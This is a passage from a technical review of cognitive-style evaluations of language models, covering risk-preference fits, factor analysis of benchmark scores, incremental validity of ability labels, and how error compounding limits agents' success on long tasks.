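| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
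| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail the study's criteria of a mean error of at most 0.20 and a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10. The equations barely describe Qwen2.5 14B's choices, so its seemingly human λ of 1.91 is weak evidence that it chooses as people do.

Passing the criteria doesn't guarantee a meaningful estimate either. Qwen2.5 7B passes with a λ of 0.01, which would mean that it gives losses almost no weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat this as a boundary value and a sign of irregular choices. GPT-5 Mini's λ of exactly 4.00 looks like another boundary value. The model's γ implies that it treats a 10% chance as about 0.1%, whereas people usually give small chances too much weight.

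The choice rule may be part of the problem, because it has no separate parameter for choice noise. Raising σ increases the differences in value between large gambles, which makes the predicted choices more consistent. An estimate of σ therefore reflects both attitude to money and consistency of choice, much as the choice after one win could reflect either α or β. Adding a noise parameter and testing parameter recovery would show how much this matters.

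The parameters also depended on how the prompt expressed probabilities. The researchers first measured what numerical probability each language model assigned to phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the numbers in the gambles with the closest phrases. Even with this matching, the choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed. A risk profile estimated from numerical gambles may therefore not apply when a user describes a risk in words.

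Other studies also raise doubts about applying models of human risk preferences to language models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched the preferences of Gemma 2 9B, but it tested prospect theory with fixed parameter values, and other values might have matched better. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) fitted prospect theory to two language models and found no significant differences between simulated gender or age groups, although studies of people do find them.

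### Language models trained to predict people

All of these studies use a small cognitive model to describe a language model. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is instead a language model that predicts human behavior. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Its billions of weights are not interpretable parameters like a learning rate, and its accuracy does not show how an ordinary chatbot makes decisions.

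Much smaller models can predict people's choices about as well as Centaur. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Centaur's data. They measured the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, where lower is better. Training improved a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, close to the 0.524 of their Centaur reproduction. This means the model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 48% before training and 59% after. With more trainable weights, the same small model reached 0.513, better than Centaur.

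That result applies to new participants in familiar experiments. Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where scores for the eight most comparable models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat an untrained Qwen3 14B on the new experiments.

Such models use the content of the task, although critics have suggested that they ignore it and mostly exploit regularities in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this criticism by hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback while keeping the choice history and prompt layout. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and left them worse than chance.

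Predicting people's choices is different from playing a game as people do. In Guiomar and colleagues' button task, two versions of Centaur performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models, and their fitted parameters were far from the human ones. When predicting a person's choice, Centaur is usually given that person's earlier choices, but in the button task it had to continue from its own, in an experiment unlike those it was trained on.

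Oh and Gobet propose using the trained language models to estimate a noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given how variable people are. If a learning model with two parameters predicts human choices almost as well as a trained language model does, a better theory has little left to explain, but if it predicts them much worse, its equations are missing something. The estimate is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Oh and Gobet do not regard the trained models themselves as theories of cognition, because they don't explain how anyone arrives at a choice.

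Oh and Gobet started their training from base models, partly because Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that turning a model into an assistant makes it less aligned with human behavior. But CogBench had found that training on human feedback made models more human-like. The two studies used different models and may have defined human likeness differently, since a model can have average metrics close to the human ones and still predict a particular person's next choice poorly.

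## Whether ability labels add information to a general capability score

A cognitive battery gives each model a profile of separate scores for abilities such as working memory and cognitive control. The profile is useful only if a developer can learn something different from each score. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, and CogBench found that models with more parameters scored higher across its tasks. Critics therefore suspect that the scores are just measures of general capability with psychological labels.

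### One factor behind many scores

The suspicion rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from the correlations between tests. It looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. With a single factor, the equation for each test is:

standardized score = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, and the rest comes from measurement error and anything specific to that test. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, two such tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72, and the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first and 64% in the second. A general factor is a single factor that accounts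 for most of the differences between models across many tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran this analysis on 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

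They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing and see this as a reason to add cognitive tests. But they left their own three tests out of the analysis, so it can't show whether those tests measure anything different.

### Earlier studies and the role of model size

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) argued against a single ability in the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on the language-modeling factor (r = −0.50), a difference that a single total would hide.

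However, their three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models. The factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) tested many more language models and found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac had planned to separate four abilities known from human intelligence research, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. In people, it is 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

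The choice of tests probably strengthened the factor, as Ilić and Gignac acknowledge. Nine of their 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or higher.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate measurement error from other variation in scores. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasized math and coding, and the third programming.

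| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which spreads the variance more evenly among them.

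A small component can still matter for a particular purpose. Ruan and colleagues' programming component explained only a small part of the differences on ordinary benchmarks, but they report that programming ability drives performance on agent tasks.

The general factor may also partly reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains much of the general factor, but models of similar size still differ in general capability.

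Kearns goes further and argues that including model size in the factor analysis removes the single dominant factor. The two largest factors then explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But the same analysis without size gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%, as long as it uses scores that Kearns transformed to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. So the transformation, rather than the treatment of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. The resulting factors still correlate with size, so they may not be independent abilities.

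The strength of the general factor also depends on how much the models vary. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across models ranging from tiny to the largest. Among models whose scores on one test are only half as spread out, the expected correlation drops to about 0.55, assuming a linear relation with constant scatter. A general score is therefore less informative for choosing among similar models than a study of 156 varied ones suggests.

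### What a cognitive score has to add

Cognitive tests may be useful despite a strong general factor, because the remaining 25% of the variance may contain important information. Their usefulness depends on their incremental validity, which is how much they improve predictions that already use existing measures.

One way to estimate it is a partial correlation. This is the correlation between a cognitive test, or probe, and an outcome after removing what a general capability score predicts about each of them:

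partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between probe and outcome, r₂ between probe and general score, and r₃ between general score and outcome. Suppose the probe correlates at 0.5 with how reliably agents finish their work. The general score correlates at 0.8 with the same outcome and at 0.6 with the probe. Then:

partial correlation = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.64)] = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

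The general score alone explains 64.0% of the variance in the outcome, and adding the probe raises this to only 64.1%. The probe's correlation of 0.5 with the outcome comes almost entirely from what it shares with the general score.

The result would be very different if the probe's correlation with the general score were 0.3. With everything else the same, the partial correlation would be 0.45, and the two measures together would explain 71% of the variance. A probe that correlates modestly with the outcome can therefore be more useful than one that correlates highly but mostly measures general capability.

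Measurement error can bias the result in either direction. If the general score is noisy, controlling for it leaves some general capability behind, and a probe that picks this up can seem to add new information. Noise in the probe itself can hide information that it does add. A study would also need roughly 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, and more if some of the models are closely related.

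### Testing the labels in CogBattery

Before asking whether a working-memory score predicts anything else, a researcher can check whether scores on different working-memory tests correlate. Kearns describes two requirements. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on two math benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, there is no statistical case for a separate mathematical ability.

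Hou and colleagues applied this reasoning to CogBattery. They sorted its 13 paradigms into five groups by origin:

| Group | Paradigms |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span, n-back, operation span |
| Cognitive control | Stroop, flanker, go/no-go |
| Episodic memory | List learning, false recognition of related words, memory for who said what |
| Social reasoning | False beliefs, nested mental states |
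| Metacognition | Confidence ratings, wagers on one's own answers |

If these labels name separate abilities in language models, then a model's scores on digit span and operation span should help predict its n-back score, beyond what its general level predicts. To test this, Hou and colleagues set aside one of the 23 model families and used the other families to build two predictions of each task score. The baseline prediction used one general score, the first principal component of the other 12 tasks. The second prediction added the average score on the other tasks in the same group, after removing the part that the general score already explained. They repeated this for every family and compared the errors:

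gain = 1 − (error with the group score / error without it)

The group score reduced the average error by about 3%, from 1.563 to 1.515. The 95% interval runs from −5.9% to 6.0%, so the true effect could be zero or an increase in error.

Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes as the cognitive ones. A grouping picked at random from these would have a 14.6% chance of doing at least as well as the cognitive grouping.

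To check whether their tests could detect groups if they existed, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which tasks from the same group belonged together about as strongly as in one human sample. In 97 of the simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the correct one. The comparison with random groupings can therefore detect groups of human strength, and the 14.6% found in the real data is evidence against groups that strong. But the interval for the gain excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations, so the fact that the real interval includes zero is only weak evidence against such groups.

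The correlations between tasks also fit the labels badly. Digit span and n-back are both working-memory tasks, but they correlated at only 0.08 across models, compared with 0.32 in people. In models, digit span correlated much more strongly with Stroop, a cognitive-control task (0.44, compared with 0.06 in people).

However, ability groups were not clearly weaker in models than in people. In the human sample with five shared tasks, correlations between tasks were on average 0.16 higher within ability groups than across them. In models they were 0.02 lower, but the interval for the difference between people and models includes zero.

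The tasks did measure something beyond general capability. The first component explained only 39% of the variance, far less than in the benchmark studies, and its share fell to 27% after Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size. Reliability was at least 0.87 for every task except wagering, so noise doesn't account for the rest. Models therefore differ consistently on individual tasks in ways that neither general capability nor the five labels capture. Some of those differences may come from response format. Grouping tasks by the kind of answer they require gave a gain of 4.6%, slightly larger than the gain from the cognitive groups, although neither gain was reliable.

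This result may not generalize. The small gain depended on the two metacognition tasks and one model family. The tasks were text adaptations, and many models probably never did 2-back as instructed. If so, their scores could not show a shared working-memory ability. The general score did not predict unseen families well either. If the errors are in standard deviations of the family averages, as they appear to be, a typical prediction was off by about 1.5 standard deviations.

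The outcomes were other tasks in the same battery. A label that fails to predict other laboratory tasks could still predict practical behavior, but showing this would require evidence from that behavior. Hou and colleagues say that finding no reliable advantage for the cognitive groups over random ones does not show that the two are equivalent.

### A correlation of 0.86 from ten models

Haznitrama and colleagues found that, across ten models, the average score on their NeuroCognition tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. They take this as evidence that NeuroCognition predicts general capability, and they also maintain that it measures distinct abilities. A correlation this high supports the first claim but makes the second harder to demonstrate.

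It is also imprecise. The usual method for finding the interval converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 1.29

With ten models, the standard error of z is 1 / √(10 − 3), or 0.38. The 95% interval for z is 0.55 to 2.03, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.50 to 0.97. The two averages could therefore share anywhere from 25% to 93% of their variance, so the cognitive tests could add a lot of new information or almost none.

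The results for individual tests are more relevant to incremental validity. Haznitrama and colleagues matched each of their three tests with a benchmark that seemed to make similar demands:

| NeuroCognition test | Matched benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 0.87 | 6 |
| Box search, hard text version | Questions about a long text given in small pieces | 0.43 | 10 |
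| Card sorting, hard text version | Switching tasks within a conversation | 0.24 | 10 |

Only the correlation for the visual puzzles (0.87) is statistically significant. Scores on those puzzles had almost no correlation with the general benchmark average (0.09), so they come closest to meeting the requirements for incremental validity, which are a strong relation to an outcome and little overlap with general capability. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.87 correlation is about 0.20 to 0.99. The puzzles and the outcome test also both involve abstract patterns, so the correlation may show only that similar puzzles give similar results.

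Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the other two correlations are low because the cognitive tests are more demanding than the benchmarks. They may be right, but this explanation weakens the argument for using the tests as predictors, since a developer usually wants to predict performance on tasks that differ from the test.

### A failure that every model shares

Factor analysis examines differences between models, whereas a condition contrast can reveal a failure within one model. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Three models take an n-back test with ordinary non-targets and with lures:

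| | Correct on ordinary non-targets | Correct on lures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Model B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model C | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

The two columns of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. But lures lower every model's score by 30 points, which a developer would want to know. This loss cannot show up in any correlation because it is the same for all three models.

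This is a sound defense of using cognitive tests to locate failures. Even a strong general factor can't show that a well-controlled contrast is wrong, and it doesn't reveal which errors a model makes.

The defense does not apply to cognitive profiles that compare models. In the example, model C is no more vulnerable to lures than model A, but a reader who saw only accuracy on lures would think it was. The lure scores rank the models in the same order as the control scores.

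### Strong effects that rank individuals poorly

Another defense comes from research on people. Hou and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Hedge, Powell and Sumner describe a "reliability paradox", where tasks with robust effects often don't measure individual differences reliably. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone is slower when a color word conflicts with the color it's printed in, which makes the effect easy to reproduce. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, the task has little real difference between people to measure.

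Subtracting one condition from the other makes this worse, because it removes what the conditions have in common and keeps the errors of both. If the two conditions are equally reliable and have the same spread, then:

reliability of the contrast = (reliability of each condition − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two conditions each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the contrast between them has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Two such contrasts would have an expected correlation of 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same ability, so a battery of unreliable contrasts can fail to detect real abilities.

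The paradox does not explain CogBattery's main result, because Hou and colleagues based that analysis on overall performance scores, nearly all of which were reliable. It is more relevant to their second analysis, which used 12 of the battery's key measures, many of them contrasts. In that analysis, the cognitive groups made predictions about 2% worse, again with an interval that includes zero. Unreliable contrasts could produce such a result whether or not the abilities exist.

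CogBattery's overall Stroop score averages accuracy with and without conflict, so it also measures how well a model follows instructions and reads the prompt. Hou and colleagues got a more reliable score by averaging the two accuracies instead of subtracting one from the other, but the subtraction is what makes the task specific to response conflict.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem with language models, which can answer thousands of items without getting tired. More items reduce measurement error, which makes contrasts more reliable. But if all models truly lose the same number of points, adding items won't make the contrast useful for ranking them.

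### Damaging a model to see what a benchmark needs

Another way to test ability labels is to damage a model and see which benchmark scores drop. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and contextual recall. They had another model, o4-mini, write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Experts who reviewed a sample of the questions chose the intended ability 92% of the time.

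For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how much every parameter contributed to answering its questions:

importance = |gradient of the error with respect to the parameter × value of the parameter|

The gradient measures how quickly the model's error changes as the parameter changes, so the product approximates the effect of removing the parameter. They then set the most important 1.024% to zero, leaving the attention components alone, because damaging those made the model incoherent. Finally, they ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and calculated an ability impact score:

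impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after damage) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Llama 3.1 8B got 77.3% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems right. Removing its "quantitative reasoning" parameters lowered accuracy to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04 (3.1 / 77.3). Removing its "contextual recall" parameters lowered accuracy slightly more, to 73.5%, an impact of 0.05. The largest impacts came from removing the parameters for long-term knowledge and those for understanding how entities in a text relate to one another.

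Other benchmarks also had unexpected profiles. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on the parameters for temporal and commonsense reasoning, and only modestly on those for deduction. Removing the parameters for long-term knowledge, among others, even raised accuracy on the test by one or two points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the abilities it requires. Alternatively, the method may not isolate those abilities. It would be odd for a math benchmark to depend less on quantitative reasoning than on general knowledge. The parameters that matter most for one set of questions may also matter for answering any question. The experts' agreement shows that the questions fit their labels, but not that the parameters do. The most direct check would be to remove the parameters for one ability and test whether performance falls more on that ability's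 questions than on the other nine sets.

The agreement between models is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Kim and colleagues compared the profiles of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64 and every value was above 0.5, which they treat as evidence of broad consistency. But pairs of profiles made from random numbers would usually score above 0.5 too.

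Unlike factor analysis, this approach can show whether two abilities depend on different parts of the network, by damaging one part and testing both abilities. Such abilities could still rise together across models because developers improve both at once. The published results don't yet separate the abilities cleanly enough to validate the labels. They also don't measure incremental validity, because they explain benchmark scores rather than improve a prediction.

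### Cognitive tests, benchmarks and games

Cognitive scores would also add information if some of them correlated more with one kind of performance than another. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared question-answering benchmarks with interactive games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. It reports that the games distinguished stronger models from weaker ones better than the benchmarks did. Causal and logical reasoning tests correlated with both the benchmarks and the games, while tests of executive functions and social or emotional skills correlated more with the games.

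This is the most encouraging evidence for separate labels, because a single general factor would not obviously explain why executive and social tests relate more closely to games. Playing with a partner also plausibly requires skills that answering isolated questions does not.

But Hou and colleagues list the study as covering only nine models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.87. Differences between two such correlations are usually even harder to establish. A stronger correlation with games is also not enough to show incremental validity. If games separate models better than benchmarks do, they may be a better measure of general capability, and a cognitive test could correlate with them for that reason. To rule this out, a researcher would have to predict game performance from benchmark scores, then check whether adding the executive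 and social tests improves the prediction for models that were not used to fit it.

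## Predicting the reliability of agents on long tasks

An agent that repairs a large program may edit dozens of files, run tests and read thousands of lines of output before it finishes. Agents complete such long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps, less often than short ones. The failures described in earlier sections, such as losing track of a changing state or repeating outdated values, may be part of the reason. But agents would fail more often on longer tasks even without these problems, because a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake.

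### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then:

success = pⁿ

To find how long a task the agent can manage, choose a minimum success rate s and solve pⁿ = s for n. Taking logarithms gives n × log(p) = log(s), so:

horizon = log(s) / log(p), rounded up to a whole step

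With s = 0.5, the horizon is the first step at which success falls below half:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | First step with success below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,932 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete, even when progress on short benchmarks appears to be slowing. Cognitive batteries can miss these gains. On a test of 100 items, a model with 99% accuracy and one with 99.9% would usually differ by only a mistake or two, although the second has ten times the horizon of the first.

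### The horizon residual

Compounding gives a prediction that researchers can compare with what agents actually do. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose dividing a long task into stages that a program can check. The same agent then attempts each stage separately, from a prepared starting point where the earlier stages are already complete. If q₁ is its success rate on stage 1, q₂ on stage 2, and so on, then:

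predicted success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

Their example is an agent that makes four independent repairs, each with an 80% success rate when attempted alone. Compounding predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. If it does so in only 10%, the horizon residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual near zero means that compounding accounts for the result, and a negative one means that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and fixed its own mistakes.

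The residual can also be split by stage to show where the shortfall appears. If rᵢ is the success rate on stage i during the full task, among attempts that reach that stage, then the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ) over all stages. In the example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the shortfall would be largest at the third repair. But the cause could be earlier, such as a bad edit that did no harm until then.

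Measuring a residual takes many attempts. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the full task, Peng and colleagues' approximate variance formula gives a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval is about 0.53 to 2.29 nats, so the agent could be underperforming by a factor of 1.7 to 10. Most of this uncertainty comes from the full task, where a 10% success rate gives only five successes.

Multiplying average success rates can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. In a result cited in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o succeeded on retail customer-service tasks 61% of the time on a single attempt. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would succeed on all of eight attempts only 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The actual figure was 25%, presumably because some tasks were easy enough for it to succeed nearly every time. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend calculating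 the prediction for each task separately and then averaging.

A positive residual can have several causes. Long tool outputs may have distracted the agent, or it may have forgotten the goal or damaged the files it was working on. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with the history of a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the word stands for −5, the correct answer is 7. The model needs no outside knowledge and has nothing to plan, so any mistakes must occur in carrying out the steps.

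All the models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. This was partly because the risk of a mistake compounds over turns, and partly because accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The simple formula assumes that this accuracy stays constant.

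As the history grew longer, it also accumulated the model's own errors. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

Even when every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Hu and Lewis saw something similar in n-back, where planting wrong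 answers made Gemma more likely to follow the wrong rule.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. The trained models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned, and the software also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, so the training and the deletion could both have helped. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning, but this works only when the agent can safely forget everything older.

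Reasoning also allowed models to complete far more steps in a single reply. Without written steps, even the largest models could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. With reasoning, and a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. These are all 2025 models, but their results show that the steep decline on long WMIP lists, where models could not write out their steps, is a poor predictor of how models that can reason will perform.

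Evidence that self-conditioning affects agents on realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues went through failures that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do. To show that the history caused the repetition, researchers would have to replace the history, as in the running-total task.

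### Working with code the agent has already changed

An agent's earlier actions also change the files it has to work with. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fix a series of bugs in the same software project under three conditions:

| Condition | Code at the start of each bug | Conversation history |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Earlier bugs fixed correctly | New for each bug |
| Sequential | The agent's own earlier changes | New for each bug |
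| Sequential with memory | The agent's own earlier changes | Kept from earlier bugs |

Comparing the repaired and sequential conditions shows the effect of inherited code, and comparing the two sequential conditions shows the effect of inherited conversation.

Peng and colleagues report that, across 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 projects, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from repaired code but only 36.5% when they started from code left by their own earlier attempts. These rates are per bug, so a constant error rate compounding over the chain can't explain the difference. Of the 663 failures on later bugs when agents started from their own code, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed from repaired code. An agent's results vary from run to run, so some of these bugs would probably have gone unfixed on a second attempt from repaired code too.

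The 22-point drop is good evidence that an agent's earlier work can make its later work harder, but not of a memory failure. The agent began a new conversation for each bug, so there was no old text to distract the model. A skilled human programmer would also have more trouble with code that someone else had broken. The repaired version also includes the official tests for the earlier bugs, which may have given agents useful information.

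The gap is even larger on SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that Peng and colleagues describe. It has 98 programming milestones from seven projects. Agents score around 80% or higher when they attempt milestones separately, but the best score for continuous work on the same code is 38.03%. One agent's score on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Peng and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't yet account for compounding, which arises because some milestones depend on earlier ones. A rough calculation suggests that compounding doesn't fully explain the scikit-learn score. If the scores are success rates, only a chain of about 22 dependent milestones would bring 93.2% down to 21.1%, and the seven projects average 14 milestones each. A proper calculation would need the actual dependencies between milestones.

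### Tracking scores and tool use

If cognitive tests measure something that matters for agents, models that do well on them should also make better agents. Hou and colleagues tested this by comparing 18 models' WMIP scores with their December 2025 scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public leaderboard for tool use.

They measured the relation with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models on two tests. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.449 means that about 72% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.716 means that about 86% are. The table shows correlations with the overall leaderboard score:

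| Test | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, number only | 0.449 | 0.042 to 0.836 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 0.716 | 0.532 to 0.856 |
| Updates that cancel out | 0.270 | −0.135 to 0.683 |
| Tracking with written steps | 0.633 | 0.427 to 0.784 |

The tracking score is related to tool use, but simple arithmetic is more strongly related. The difference between the two relations is −0.267, with an interval from −0.661 to 0.094, so the data don't establish which predicts tool use better. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, which are closer to what agents do, arithmetic's advantage is larger (0.740 against 0.417), but that difference is also uncertain.

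The output limit affects this comparison because it cut off most of the replies from four models. Without those models, the difference is 0.096 in favor of tracking, and the interval again includes zero.

Hou and colleagues' published scores also allow a rough check of incremental validity, with arithmetic in the place of a general capability score. Across the 18 models, the tracking and arithmetic tests correlate with each other at about 0.58. The formula for a partial correlation also applies to Kendall's τ:

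partial correlation = (0.449 − 0.577 × 0.716) / √[(1 − 0.577²) × (1 − 0.716²)] ≈ 0.06

After controlling for arithmetic, the tracking score has almost no relation to tool use, while arithmetic still has a partial correlation of about 0.63 with tool use after controlling for tracking. This is only weak evidence that the tracking test adds nothing to the prediction from arithmetic, because there are so few models and truncation lowered some tracking scores. But the result doesn't show that the test adds anything either.

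The higher correlations also warrant caution. Eight of the 18 models got every arithmetic item right, and most got every tracking item right when they wrote out their steps. These tests can therefore distinguish weak models from strong ones but can't rank the strongest, which developers are most likely to use as agents.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict results for models or tasks left out of the analysis. The leaderboard measures how well models use tools, not how much their performance declines on longer tasks. The researchers recommend using WMIP to find where accuracy declines under particular conditions, not as a substitute for evaluating tool use.

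### How well short tasks predict long ones

A cognitive test should also be compared with a much more obvious predictor of success on long tasks, which is success on short tasks of the same kind. Khanal and colleagues provide the data for this comparison. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from "short", taking a person up to five minutes, to "very long", taking at least two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two setups, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

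In the standard setup, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium tasks and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long tasks. The decline depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One reason is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its length for an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25.

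Khanal and colleagues conclude that ranking models by capability (success on short tasks) gives a substantially different order from ranking them by reliability (success on very long tasks). Their main example is GLM-4.5 Air, which falls from first on short tasks to fourth on very long ones. But the top four models' success rates on short tasks were within two percentage points of one another, with margins of error of four or five points. Another table in the paper gives slightly different success rates and puts GLM-4.5 Air fourth in both rankings.

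The overall rank correlation between short and very long tasks is about 0.80 in one table and 0.92 in the other, so the rankings mostly agree, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each succeeded on about 75% of short tasks, but on 54.5% and 34.3% of very long ones, respectively. A cognitive test could be useful for explaining such exceptions.

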